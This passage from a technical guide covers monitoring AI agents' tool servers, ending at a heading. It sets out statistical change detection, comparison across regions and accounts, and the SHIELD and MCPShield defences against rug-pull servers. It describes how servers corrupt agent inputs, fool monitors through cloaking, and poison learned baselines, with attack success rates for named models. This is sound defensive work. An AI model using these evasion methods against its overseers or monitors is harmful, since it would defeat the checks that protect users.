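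After each alarm, Stability Monitor uses the latest responses as its new baseline. This is reasonable for measuring how often an endpoint changes, but too risky for a tool server, where a person should approve each new baseline.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A plain product of e-values shrinks during a long quiet period. After 30 checks, each with a p-value of 0.5, it would be about 0.00003. A real change would then have to reverse that whole decline before it triggered an alarm.

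The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, avoids this by resetting its running total to zero whenever it would become negative. Each day the client subtracts the normal distance and a small allowance k from the measured distance, then adds the result to the total. The client raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting k to half the shift that the chart should detect.

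Suppose a noisy tool's daily distance averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the client wants to detect a rise to 0.15. Then k is 0.025, and the client subtracts 0.125 from each day's distance. Distances of 0.11, 0.17, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.19 produce running totals of 0, 0.045, 0.06, 0.035 and 0.10. A lasting rise to 0.15 adds an average of 0.025 a day to the total, so with h at 0.25 it triggers an alarm after about ten days. An alarm triggered by any single day's distance three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 days to detect the same rise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, both would give a false alarm about once every two to two and a half years.

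The usual measure of false alarms for such charts is the average run length, which is the average number of checks before an unchanged tool triggers an alarm. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) describes e-detectors, a family of methods that combine e-values with a similar safeguard to keep a long unchanged period from delaying detection. An e-detector with its threshold at 1,000 has an average run length of at least 1,000 checks. According to the paper, a long average still allows a false alarm eventually and may conceal a cluster of early ones.

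*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also gives a limit on the risk of an early false alarm for one such detector. At a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 30 checks is at most 30/1,000, or 3%. A stricter version in the paper limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but it gives less and less weight to changes that start later, so it takes longer to detect them. For a tool that an organisation may use for years, limiting the average run length is more practical.

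Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but always makes detection slower or less complete. *KAISEN* (2026) used a CUSUM chart to monitor a clinical risk model for growing unfairness, with 48 artificial shifts, and did not detect all of them at any threshold. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms to less than a fifth, but detections fell from 41 to 38 and the average delay almost doubled.

The same kind of chart can be used to monitor a model judge, whose behaviour may drift if its provider updates it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes having clinicians recheck a random sample of a judge's verdicts and charting how often they disagree with it. A rise could mean the judge has changed, the system it assesses has changed, or the cases have become harder, so an alarm should prompt a review of all three.

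An organisation that monitors many tools also has to account for false alarms adding up across them. If 1,000 unchanged tools each have an average run length of 1,000 daily checks, the monitor will produce about one false alarm a day. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) runs a separate e-detector for each stream of data and applies a multiple-testing rule to all their values at every step. A simpler remedy is to raise each tool's threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000. This only about doubles the number of checks needed to detect a change, because the evidence multiplies from one check to the next once a tool has changed.

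## Comparing responses across regions, accounts and clients

Cross-context comparison compares the answers that different callers get from a server at nearly the same moment. Unlike replaying a probe bank, which compares the server with its own past, it doesn't need a reference from a time when the server was trustworthy. If `convert` returns 95 euros in Berlin and 93 in São Paulo, someone should investigate, even if nobody knows which figure is right.

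Simultaneous calls also let a monitor test live data. The probe bank for `convert` had to use past dates because today's rate changes throughout the day. But two callers who ask for today's rate in the same second should get the same number, so a monitor can test the conversions that most users request.

### Differential testing

Software engineers call the general technique differential testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital applied it to C compilers. They generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler produced a different result, they had found a possible bug without having to work out the right answer in advance. One compiler, for example, failed on hexadecimal numbers with too many leading zeros.

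McKeeman also describes two weaknesses that apply equally to tool servers. Two compilers can give different results that are both correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. The engineers also discarded every test on which all the compilers agreed, so they would have missed any fault that all the compilers shared.

Gulzar, Zhu and Han's *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* describes a variant used at Google, in which engineers run the same input through two versions of one program. Cross-context comparison sends the same input to one service from different callers. McKeeman points out that configuration files and environment variables are also inputs, since they affect a program's behaviour, and that testers tend to forget them. A caller's region and account are forgotten inputs of the same kind. They can change the answer to a tool call even though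 they aren't among its arguments.

### What the protocol allows to vary

Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol specification has required that a server's tool list not depend on the connection or on earlier requests sent over it. The list may depend on the credentials that accompany the request, and it may change over time.

Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, proposed this rule to make lists easier to cache. Under the previous revision, a list could change during a session, and clients disagreed about what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one from launch to exit. A client could not assume that a list from one session was valid in the next. Clients send credentials with every request, so a server can still vary its list by account without remembering anything about the connection.

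The rule also bans a previously allowed design in which a database server listed its `query` tool only after the client had called `connect_database`. The server must now list both tools from the start.

| Difference between two tool lists | Status since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two connections at the same moment, same credentials | Breaks the rule |
| Before and after a call to another tool, because of that call | Breaks the rule |
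| A free account and a paid account | Allowed |
| Monday and Tuesday | Allowed |
| Two accounts, both lists marked "public" | Allowed by the rule, but the label is wrong |
| Two client names, same credentials | Against a recommendation |
| Same tools in a different order | Against a recommendation |

The "public" label lets users share a cached copy, so it suits only lists that are identical for everybody. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) notes that clients report their own names and nobody verifies them. Servers should therefore not change their behaviour based on a client's name.

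The rule is less clear about region, which it doesn't mention. A caller's network address belongs to the connection, so a server that gives one account different lists in Berlin and São Paulo appears to break the rule. But Alexander accepts that a list can change with a new deployment, and an operator who runs separate deployments in Europe and Brazil could argue that each has its own list. A staged rollout is another borderline case. If the rollout assigns requests at random, the client can recognise it by listing the tools several times from each city, because both lists will appear in both.

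Servers that depend on sessions can stay on the older revision, where the rule doesn't apply, so a monitor should record which revision each server uses. Such servers are probably rare. Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers in which 90% never referred to the session identifier in their own code and only 2.5% stored application data under it.

The rule covers lists, not results, so `convert` can return 95 to one caller and 93 to another without breaking it, although the recommendation about client names also covers results. A monitor can therefore report some list differences as violations, but it has to investigate a difference in results before calling it a fault.

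### Setting up a comparison

Suppose a company has offices in Berlin and São Paulo and calls `convert` through a paid account. The monitor should call `convert` in contexts that resemble the company's real ones, including the account type and the client's name and version. A natural baseline is the paid account in Berlin with the usual client.

The monitor then changes one factor at a time. It uses the same account and client in São Paulo, then a free account in Berlin, then a different client name in Berlin. If it changed the city and the account together, either change could have caused a different answer.

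In each comparison, the monitor sends the same input several times from both contexts within a few seconds. The repeats are necessary because a tool may give the same caller different answers to the same input. The monitor should also shuffle the order of the calls. If it made all the calls from Berlin first and the exchange rate changed halfway through, the answers would differ by city even if the tool treated both cities the same.

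One call may also affect the next, for example if a server records which addresses have contacted it. Pouryousef and colleagues opened a fresh session for every call when they tested whether advertisements in tool results depend on the query, but they acknowledge that servers could still have kept information about their address. Giving each context its own address reduces this problem.

The experiment varied the query instead of the caller, but it shows how exact repeats of a query can help separate a real effect from ordinary variation. Compared with exact repeats, changing the topic lowered the overlap between advertisements by 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The topic had no effect on 45% of the tools, while 29% replaced almost all their advertisements. A monitor should report its results separately for each tool, because an average can hide such differences.

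### How likely is a split by chance?

Suppose the monitor sends one probe three times from São Paulo and three times from Berlin, and gets three answers of 95 and three of 93. If the city made no difference, any three of the six calls would be equally likely to return 93. Of the 20 ways to choose three calls out of six, two put all the 93s in one city. A split of three and three would therefore divide exactly by city one time in ten by chance.

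One probe splitting this way is weak evidence, but the chance of six independent probes all doing so by coincidence is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. The probes are independent only if the monitor shuffles the order of calls separately for each one. If all six share the same shuffled order, one change in the exchange rate could produce the same misleading split in every probe.

Less even splits say much less about the city.

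| Split of the six answers | Pattern that points to the city | Chance if the city makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Each city has its own answer | 10% |
| 4 and 2 | Both rarer answers come from one city | 40% |
| 5 and 1 | The odd answer comes from one city | 100% |

More repeats of a single probe also strengthen the evidence. With 12 calls from each city, the probability of a perfect split by chance is about one in 1.35 million. This takes 24 calls, while six probes repeated three times from each city take 36. But six probes cover more inputs. For example, a single probe that converts dollars to euros would never reveal an operator who skims only from yen conversions.

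Repeated calls are especially useful during a staged rollout. If 5% of requests reach a new version at random, single calls from two cities will get different versions 9.5% of the time, so a nightly check would report a false regional difference about every ten days. With three calls from each city, the chance that one city gets only the new version and the other only the old is about one in 4,700.

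### Identical accounts as controls

A difference that would arise by chance only one time in a million shows that the two machines making the calls got different treatment. The cause could be region or anything else that differs between the machines.

Companies often test a new version on a random half of their accounts and keep each account in its group. Two identical accounts then have a 50% chance of landing in different groups, and if they do, they may get different answers to every probe. Someone monitoring a server with one free and one paid account could easily mistake this for a difference between free and paid service.

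The remedy is to use several accounts of each type and count accounts instead of calls. If three paid accounts all get 95 and three free accounts all get 93, the probability of such a clean split by chance is again one in ten. Sending more probes doesn't reduce it, because they all come from the same six accounts. With six accounts of each type, the probability of an equally clean split would fall to one in 462.

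Researchers who study web personalisation have long used identical accounts as controls. In 2013, Hannak and colleagues compared Google search results for different accounts with those for an identical control account, which let them separate personalisation from the ordinary variation between two searches. They found personalisation in 11.7% of results, according to Pouryousef and colleagues. Hannak's group later studied price discrimination by online shops. Datta, Tschantz and Datta used their program AdFisher to run similar browser experiments with significance tests, and found that female profiles received fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs.

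An organisation may struggle to obtain a dozen accounts with a commercial tool server. Two identical accounts are still much better than one, because any difference between their responses shows that accounts vary for reasons unrelated to their type.

### More contexts, more comparisons

Ten contexts form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). If each pair has a 5% chance of a false alarm, each round will produce two or three false alarms on average, even when the server treats every caller the same. To keep the total risk at 5%, the monitor can divide the 5% by 45, which gives 0.11% per pair. Three probes meet that threshold if, with three calls from each context, the responses to every probe split perfectly by context, because the probability of all three splitting that way by chance is 0.1%.

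Testing every combination of five regions, two account types and three client names takes 30 contexts, which form 435 pairs to compare. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline takes only eight contexts and seven comparisons. With 20 probes, each run three times per context, that is 480 calls instead of 1,800.

The smaller design would miss a server that treats only free accounts in Brazil differently, because it tests the free account only from Berlin and uses only the paid account from São Paulo. It is best to start with the eight contexts and add the combinations that real users have. For example, a company whose Brazilian staff all use one client should test that client from Brazil.

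### Tools whose answers vary

A tool that summarises web pages with a language model may give a different answer every time, so an exact split between cities is unlikely. The monitor can instead check whether answers from different cities differ by more than the tool's self-distance. Suppose two summaries from the same city differ by 0.40 on average. An average difference of 0.41 between cities would give little reason to suspect the region, but 0.60 would be worth investigating.

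*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of this kind for checking whether a provider serves the language model it names. The test compares a set of answers from the provider with a set from a trusted copy of the model. One version counts how many characters or words must be replaced to turn one answer into another, and raises an alarm if answers from different sets need significantly more replacements than answers from the same set. This is a form of maximum mean discrepancy. It needs only the answers, so a monitor could use it to compare two regions without trusting either.

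*DiFR* (2025) describes a newer audit by Zhu and colleagues, the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the provider's answer among the local ones. The ranks spread evenly if the provider serves the same model and tend to bunch if it serves another. The test needs only one call to the provider per prompt, but the auditor must be able to run the model and see its probabilities. Users of a tool server usually cannot, so the comparison between two sets of answers is more practical for them.

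### Innocent reasons for a difference

Many differences between contexts have ordinary causes, and most of these leave a recognisable pattern.

| Cause | What the monitor sees | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Local content | Steady differences by region, such as local news or "95,00" for "95.00" | They disappear when the input specifies the place and language |
| Caches | One region lags behind another | The answers agree once the cache expires |
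| Staged rollout | Two answers at random, or one region ahead of the rest | It ends when the rollout does |
| Experiments | Steady answers within an account, but differences between identical accounts | Control accounts differ too |
| Permissions | Fewer tools or records for one account | It disappears when both accounts have the same permissions |
| Rate limits | Errors after a burst of calls | Slower calls succeed |

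More specific inputs can prevent many local differences. A weather tool that infers the caller's city from the network address will return different results across regions, but it should return the same result everywhere for "Berlin, Germany, in degrees Celsius". If a tool accepts a region or language as an argument, every probe should set it.

A rollout is easier to recognise if the monitor records version numbers. According to the protocol's overview, servers should now include their name and version in every result. If Berlin's answers come from version 2.1 and São Paulo's from version 2.0, a rollout is the most likely explanation. However, nobody verifies these numbers, so a dishonest operator could report a false version to make discrimination look like a rollout. If the difference lasts for months, the monitor should stop treating it as a rollout.

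The protocol's new caching fields apply to lists and stored resources but not to the results of tool calls. An outdated exchange rate in one region therefore comes from a cache inside the server or at its data supplier. The client has no way to request that this cache be bypassed, so the monitor can only wait and repeat the call.

A monitor that compares contexts should record errors as carefully as answers, saving the full text of each one. The text can show whether a probe in São Paulo hit a rate limit ("too many requests") or a regional block ("not available in your country"). The prober that Pouryousef and colleagues used stopped testing a server after three errors in a row, and its logs did not record why each run stopped. Those logs were adequate for counting advertisements but not for comparing contexts.

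The client software can also affect whether a service answers. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared automated web crawlers, AI agents and human visitors. Websites turned the agents away less often than they did other crawlers, but a conventional crawler with a patched automation framework was turned away about as rarely as the agents. The agents also recorded tracking that did not occur during human visits. A monitor that runs on different software from the company's agents may therefore record differences that its own software causes.

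### How many contexts must agree

Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that let browsers confirm a website's identity, already compare answers across networks on a large scale. Before issuing a certificate, they check that the applicant controls the domain. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near the authority could pass this check for somebody else's domain. To prevent this, the CA/Browser Forum (2024), which sets the industry's rules, required authorities to repeat the check from several places on the internet.

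The requirement has become stricter in stages. *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (Bonjean, 2026) explains that certificate authorities have needed at least three remote checkpoints since 15 March 2026, and that the checkpoints confirming the result must lie in at least two of the internet's registry regions. According to SwissSign, one such authority, the minimum rises to four checkpoints in June 2026 and five in December.

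Another certificate authority, Sectigo, began running the remote checks in February 2025 but at first only reported failures. That September, it began blocking certificates when the checks failed. A similar trial period would help when monitoring tool servers, because staff could identify harmless differences before any alarm cut off a tool.

An earlier proposal, *Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008), compares servers' public keys, which are used to prove a server's identity, across networks and over time. A group of at least five "notary" servers regularly connects to other servers and records their keys. A client that receives an unfamiliar key asks the notaries what they have seen. It accepts the key if enough notaries have recorded the same one for long enough, for example four out of five over the past week.

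If the client requires all five notaries to agree, one broken notary can make it reject a genuine key. A lower threshold avoids this, but an attacker then needs fewer notaries to report a false key.

This voting rule would be a mistake for a tool server. A certificate authority can discount one dissenting checkpoint, which may be faulty, because it only needs to establish whether the applicant controls the domain. A monitor of `convert` needs to detect even one caller who gets a different answer. If nine contexts return 95 and the tenth returns 93, a rule that required eight to agree would pass the tool even though the tenth caller is losing money. The monitor should instead repeat the call from the tenth context, preferably from a second machine there, and report the difference if it persists.

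### Servers that recognise the monitor

Some websites deliberately show inspectors a different page, a practice known as cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes several methods. A site may read the browser name the visitor reports, or compare the visitor's IP address with a list of addresses belonging to security companies and data centres. Visitors on the list get a harmless page, while people at home get the malicious one.

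Many monitors run in cloud data centres, whose address ranges are publicly known, so a tool server's operator could return one result to data centres and a different one to everybody else. A monitor comparing ten regions would miss this difference if it connected from a data centre in every region. At least one context should therefore use an ordinary office or home connection. This matters less if the company running the monitor also runs its agents in the cloud, because the monitor's address then looks like theirs.

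Changing only the client's name is a simple test for the other kind of cloaking. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how online shops treat AI agents, mentions an open-source program that fetches a shop's pages under the names of several AI agents and compares each copy with the one a browser gets. The monitor can do the same with a tool server by sending the same call under its own name and under the name of the company's usual client. Servers should not act on the name, so there are few good reasons for the answers to differ. One could be that the server is working around a bug in a particular client.

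No published study appears to have compared the answers of tool servers across regions, accounts or clients. In the widest survey, Pouryousef and colleagues made their calls from one place, and the program that collected the tool lists identified itself to every server. Identifying itself was good research practice, but it means that a server could have recognised the survey and hidden its advertising. It is therefore unknown whether cloaking by tool servers is common, rare or absent. Comparison methods work on websites and language models, and nothing about tool servers would prevent them from working there too.

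### Differences reserved for one customer

An operator can also target a single customer. If `convert` returns 93 only to the company's production account, every test account will get 95, whatever its region or client.

The monitor can close part of this gap by sending some probes through the production account and comparing the answers with those from a test account. These probes carry the same credentials as real requests, but they should resemble them in other ways too, since an operator could look for accounts that convert exactly 100 dollars six times in a few seconds. It would help to copy amounts and currencies from recent real calls, space out the repeats and mix them with ordinary traffic. Today's exchange rate can change between spaced-out repeats, so these probes work better with past dates.

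Even then, the operator could limit the skimming to conversions above a million dollars, which the monitor might never send. Comparing responses across contexts therefore requires good canary inputs, just as comparing them over time does.

### When every caller gets the same wrong answer

Agreement between contexts shows only that the callers got the same treatment. If an operator lowers the rate for everybody at the same time, `convert` will return 93 in Berlin and São Paulo, to free and paid accounts alike. Replaying a stored probe from the week before would reveal the change. Wendlandt and colleagues combined comparison across contexts with comparison over time for the same reason. They assumed that an attack would be either local or brief. If an attacker controlled every route to a server, only the notaries' record of earlier keys could reveal the attack.

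A tool that has wrongly returned 93 to everyone since its first day passes both comparisons. To find that error, the monitor needs a figure from outside the server, such as a central bank's published rate or a competing tool's result. Agreement with a competing tool is weaker evidence than it looks, because two currency tools may buy their rates from the same supplier and repeat the same mistake.

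## Learning normal behaviour from live calls

If a server's operator skims only from conversions above a million dollars, the server will pass every canary input below that sum. The company's own agents may well make conversions that large, and a monitor placed between the agents and the server receives every response. The monitor can build a profile of normal behaviour from early calls and compare later responses with it. This method covers inputs that nobody thought to put in a probe bank, and it sends no test calls that a server could recognise.

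The drawback is that the monitor has no known right answer for these calls. If an agent asks what 1,240,000 yen is worth today, the monitor can only check whether the answer resembles earlier ones. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between ProbeID and monitors that compare a tool with its own history.

Profiling live calls has already exposed real faults. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses equipment alarms in an Amazon warehouse. Its tools log their version, inputs and outputs at every call, and a second agent reviews the logs in batches. The reviewing agent found that a data source had silently switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A single 0.75 could have been a genuine reading of under 1%, but the whole distribution of values had shifted. The reviewing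 agent also flagged a tool that returned "true" suspiciously often. The tool had passed its offline tests, but its live data source counted all events to date instead of only those still active. The paper does not report how many false alarms the reviewing agent raised.

A profile can contain rules as well as ranges. *SATORI* (2025) describes an earlier program, AGORA+, that infers rules that a web service's output should always satisfy. For `convert`, such a program might learn that the `currency` in the result always matches the currency requested. The rules depend on the responses it learns from. If every early call requested euros, it might infer that `currency` is always "EUR" and raise an alarm at the first request for yen.

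### SHIELD's three tiers

In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called SHIELD to detect servers that behave honestly at first and turn malicious later in the same session. SHIELD learns a profile from the early calls of each session, then puts later responses through up to three tiers of checks, starting with the one that uses the fewest resources. If a check raises a flag at or above a set severity, SHIELD blocks the response and gives the agent an error message instead.

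Suppose an agent is using the `convert` tool to convert a traveller's receipts from dollars to euros at today's rate. The first eight responses contain rates between 0.947 and 0.953. For the ninth receipt, of 100 dollars, the tool returns 93 euros at a rate of 0.93.

The structural tier takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. It flags field names on a list of known warning signs, empty results where earlier ones had content, blank fields that had values in earlier responses, and responses that omit the requested item. This response has all its usual fields and is in euros, so it passes.

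The statistical tier checks numbers against a normal band based on the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the earlier values. Suppose the middle half of the eight rates runs from 0.9485 to 0.9515, a width of 0.003. A common rule extends this range by 1.5 times its width on either side, giving a normal band from 0.944 to 0.956. SHIELD calibrates its own multiple on a separate set of tasks. The rate of 0.93 is outside the band, so SHIELD flags it. This tier also flags added or missing fields, unusual numbers of records and irregularities over time.

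The same response could pass if the receipts came from several countries. Suppose the eight earlier calls were two conversions each from Canadian dollars at 0.66, US dollars at 0.95, Swiss francs at 1.06 and pounds at 1.19. The interquartile range is then 0.32, and the normal band runs from about 0.33 to 1.61. A separate profile for each pair of currencies would be much narrower, but the monitor would need many more calls to learn it.

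The response would then go to the plausibility tier, where a language model compares it with the user's goal, the item requested and an example from the early calls, and rates it clean, suspicious or compromised. If the example is a conversion of US dollars at 0.95 from a few minutes earlier, the model may flag the 2% fall to 0.93. An example that converts pounds gives it little basis for flagging 0.93, which is a believable rate for dollars.

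### What SHIELD caught

The researchers tested SHIELD on 360 tasks, 90 in each of four areas: financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repository management. Six language models attempted the tasks as agents, with up to 15 tool calls per session. In each task, the server returned correct results for a fixed or randomly chosen number of calls and then corrupted its responses in one of nine ways. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer used the corrupted result, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation.

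Among sessions in which the agent received a corrupted response, attacks succeeded in 69.5% without SHIELD and 42.7% with it. These results use flags from the structural and statistical tiers, so they do not show what the plausibility tier would add.

| What the server does after turning malicious | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out privacy or safety notes | 90.8% | 43.1% |
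| Leaves out restrictions, as if authorisation had partly failed | 94.3% | 40.0% |
| Reverses the meaning of a result | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Shifts values step by step | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Cuts data short, as if a supplier had failed | about 53% | about 37% |
| Returns genuine data for the wrong entity | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Withholds the data | about 99% | about 99% |
| Seeks secrets in a single step | about 9% | about 7% |
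| Gathers secrets in fragments over several calls | about 24% | about 12% |

SHIELD roughly halved the success of attacks that removed fields or changed values sharply, because both changes stand out against the profile. It did almost as well against attacks that shifted values gradually. A session had at most 15 calls, so the shift had to be fairly fast to do any harm.

Genuine data for the wrong entity is much harder to detect. If an agent asks for one company's share price and receives another's, the response has the usual fields and a believable number. A canary input with a stored answer could expose the error, but only if the monitor sent it after the server had started returning wrong data. A nightly replay that opened a new session and made three calls might receive only correct answers.

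SHIELD can detect when a server withholds data, but it cannot supply the missing data. The agent still has no answer, so the benchmark counts the attack as a success. Blocking the call has some value because the agent stops for a known reason instead of retrying indefinitely.

Attempts to obtain secrets mostly failed even without SHIELD, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute to training models to resist instructions hidden in tool output. But the same models readily accepted false data. More capable models were not clearly better protected. With SHIELD in place, attacks succeeded least often against the small model o4-mini (39.2%) and most often against Claude Opus 4.8 (48.1%).

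SHIELD's effect also depended on the kind of data. It cut attack success from 70.6% to 26.8% in web browsing and from 73.8% to 28.9% in financial analysis, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% in repository management. Responses about repositories are large and have many fields, which makes the profile noisier and small changes harder to detect.

SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of clean calls, about one in 13, so an agent that makes many calls would get many false alarms. The clean calls came from the honest part of the same short sessions, so the figure doesn't reflect changes that happen over months, such as new releases and new data suppliers. The rate could be higher in long use.

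SHIELD may do worse against unfamiliar attacks, because the structural tier's list of warning signs draws on the same attack catalogue as the benchmark. Most detections came from the statistical tier, though, which does not use the catalogue. The researchers also argue that the server's honest early calls make the agent less wary. The server turned at different points in different tasks, but they left measuring how success depends on this timing to future work. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of earned trust from that of the corruption itself.

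### MCPShield

SHIELD examines only responses. *MCPShield* also tests a server before use and monitors what the server does on the machine. It works in three stages and rates drift from 1 to 5.

Before the agent uses a server, MCPShield has a language model read the tool definitions and write trial calls that contain no real user data, four per tool by default. The model judges whether each result fits the tool's description. If it rejects more than half of the results, MCPShield refuses the server. Otherwise the model makes an overall decision from the definitions and all the results.

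During real calls, the server runs in an isolated environment with a list of permitted files and network addresses. MCPShield blocks anything outside the list and records the allowed actions, which a model then checks for suspicious behaviour.

MCPShield computes the drift score last. By default, it takes the first five calls as a baseline, and after every three further calls a model compares recent behaviour with that baseline. The drift score threshold for rejecting the server is 4. The model receives at most 800 characters of output, so it could miss a change further down a long response.

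The test used 16 rug-pull servers in sessions of up to 15 calls. One server offered ordinary weather tools and replaced them with malicious versions at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call. Every attack succeeded without MCPShield, but the six models stopped about 90% of attacks on average when they used it. The table shows the share of attacks stopped at each stage and, in the last column, the share of harmless servers that MCPShield wrongly rejected in a separate test.

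| Model | Trial calls | Isolated execution | Drift score | All stages | Harmless servers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 35% | 1% | 91% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 54% | 27% | 95% | 3% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 58% | 18% | 79% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34% | 46% | 18% | 98% | 19% |
| MiniMax M2 | 22% | 44% | 18% | 84% | 12% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24% | 45% | 25% | 92% | 29% |

(The stages do not always add up to the total, because of rounding and small inconsistencies in the published figures.)

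Isolated execution stopped the most attacks for five of the six models. The drift score's contribution looks small partly because it came last and could catch only the remaining servers. It caught between 14% of those with GPT-4o mini and 88% with DeepSeek V3.2. The test had 16 servers, so these percentages are based on roughly two to six servers per model.

It is odd that the trial calls helped catch rug-pull servers, since a server that hasn't yet turned malicious should pass them. The trial calls may have counted towards the number of calls that triggered the change. A general tendency to reject servers doesn't explain the result for GPT-4o mini, which rejected more than half of the rug-pull servers at this stage but very few harmless ones. It may partly explain the result for Qwen3 235B, which rejected 29% of the harmless servers.

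These results apply to servers that an organisation runs itself. It cannot isolate a remote operator's machine or record which files its code opens. The drift score also uses those records, so for a remote server it would be based only on the definitions and responses. *MCPShield* acknowledges that remote servers still need other controls.

MCPShield also labels its trial calls as trials, so a server can behave well during them and misbehave otherwise. One set of ten test servers included a weather server that carried out hidden file and network operations only in calls without the label. MCPShield stopped all ten with every model because isolated execution caught the attacks that the trial calls missed, which made up 62% of the total with GPT-4o mini. A client of a remote server can't fall back on isolated execution, so its trial calls should look like ordinary ones.

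### Profiles learned from bad data

A profile records what a server usually does, whether or not it is correct. If `convert` has taken 2% from every conversion since its first day, the profile treats 0.93 as the normal rate, and the correct rate of 0.95 would set off the alarm. A reviewer can check a canary input's stored answer against a published rate, but a range learned from thousands of different calls has no single answer to check. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of the early live calls with another source as they arrive.

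SHIELD learns a new baseline in each session, so if a server turns malicious between sessions, SHIELD could learn the malicious behaviour as normal. An organisation can prevent this by storing a profile of the server from the vetting period and using it as the baseline in every later session.

The stored profile also has to belong to the right server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes an extension to MCP that verifies a server's identity cryptographically before the client connects. A monitor can then store each tool's baseline under the verified identity and the tool's name, which prevents an impostor from being profiled in place of the real server. Verifying identity does not protect against misconduct by the real server.

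A few bad responses among many good ones may also weaken detection, depending on the method. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on normal readings from a water-treatment test plant, then added recorded attacks to the training data as if they were normal. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms.

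Adding attacks equal to 1% of the training data made some detectors much less accurate. The score of one that measures the distance from each reading to its nearest neighbours in the training data fell from 0.85 to 0.34. If the training data contain an attack, later attacks like it have a close neighbour and look normal. Detectors that summarise the data as a whole lost far less accuracy. Four of them lost less than 0.07 in every test, even when the added attacks equalled 10% of the training data. Before any attacks were added, these four scored between 0.73 and 0.81, while the most accurate detectors scored between 0.85 and 0.88.

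The interquartile range is fairly robust to outliers. If one or two bad rates of 0.93 joined the eight dollar rates between 0.947 and 0.953, the normal band would widen only slightly and still exclude 0.93. With three bad rates among eleven, the bottom of the band would drop to about 0.90, and 0.93 would pass. A rule that accepted anything between the lowest and highest earlier values would let 0.93 pass after a single bad rate.

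### Profiles that update themselves

A fixed profile goes out of date. The dollar may be worth 0.95 euros in spring and 0.88 in autumn, and a monitor still using the spring profile would flag every correct conversion. Many monitors therefore keep learning from new data, so they may also learn to treat a slow malicious change as normal.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved that an attacker can steadily shift a simple detector's profile of normal behaviour if the profile covers only a fixed number of recent observations. The shift is far slower if the profile keeps all past data. They also found that the shift is strictly limited if the attacker supplies only a small share of the data, but this offers little protection here because a tool server's operator supplies every response.

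Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found some evidence to the contrary. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, they tried to mislead a neural network that regularly retrained itself on readings from the same type of water plant. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector and could gradually falsify sensor readings. On artificial data they could hide certain attacks, but the detector withstood all ten attacks they tried on the plant's data.

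One of the neural networks that Ozbek and colleagues tested lost half its score on data from such a plant. The results may differ from the older study's because Ozbek and colleagues put attacks straight into the training set, whereas the older detector learned only from readings that had not raised an alarm. A monitor of tool servers should likewise learn only from calls that raised no alarm. It may still be less resilient than that detector, because a plant's readings have to fit together physically, while a server's operator can change both the rate and the amount in a response so that they agree.

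When a value changes legitimately, it is safer to profile something that should stay constant. The monitor could record the difference between the results from `convert` and those from a second exchange-rate supplier, which should stay near zero throughout the year. For other fields, it can keep the vetting profile alongside the updated one and request human approval for the change when the two diverge.

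### Good behaviour during vetting

Rostamzadeh and colleagues see an advantage for the defender here. A server that misbehaves from the start may corrupt the baseline, but it also risks failing its review. If it instead behaves well until it passes, the monitor gets an accurate baseline, which later exposes the change.

The argument is sound for an abrupt change that shows up in the response. But SHIELD had a clean baseline in the experiment and 42.7% of the attacks still succeeded, so a clean baseline, though necessary for this kind of monitoring, is not enough.

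The record also covers only what happened during vetting. If reviewers used a test account, the operator may have treated them differently from paying customers. If they converted only small sums, the record contains nothing about conversions above a million dollars, so the monitor cannot use it to tell whether the operator skimmed money from one. The company would do better to begin with supervised real work, through the account its agents will use, and check the tool's answers against a second source.

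The most serious remaining gap is that an attacker could change a tool slowly enough to keep each step below the threshold. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this but leave measuring such attacks to future work. Their sessions lasted at most 15 calls, so the result for step-by-step changes does not show how SHIELD would handle a change spread over months.

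## Changes that leave the response intact

Every check described so far would pass a `convert` that still returned 95 euros but also sent each amount to an outside party. In September 2025 an email tool called postmark-mcp did much the same to real users.

### postmark-mcp

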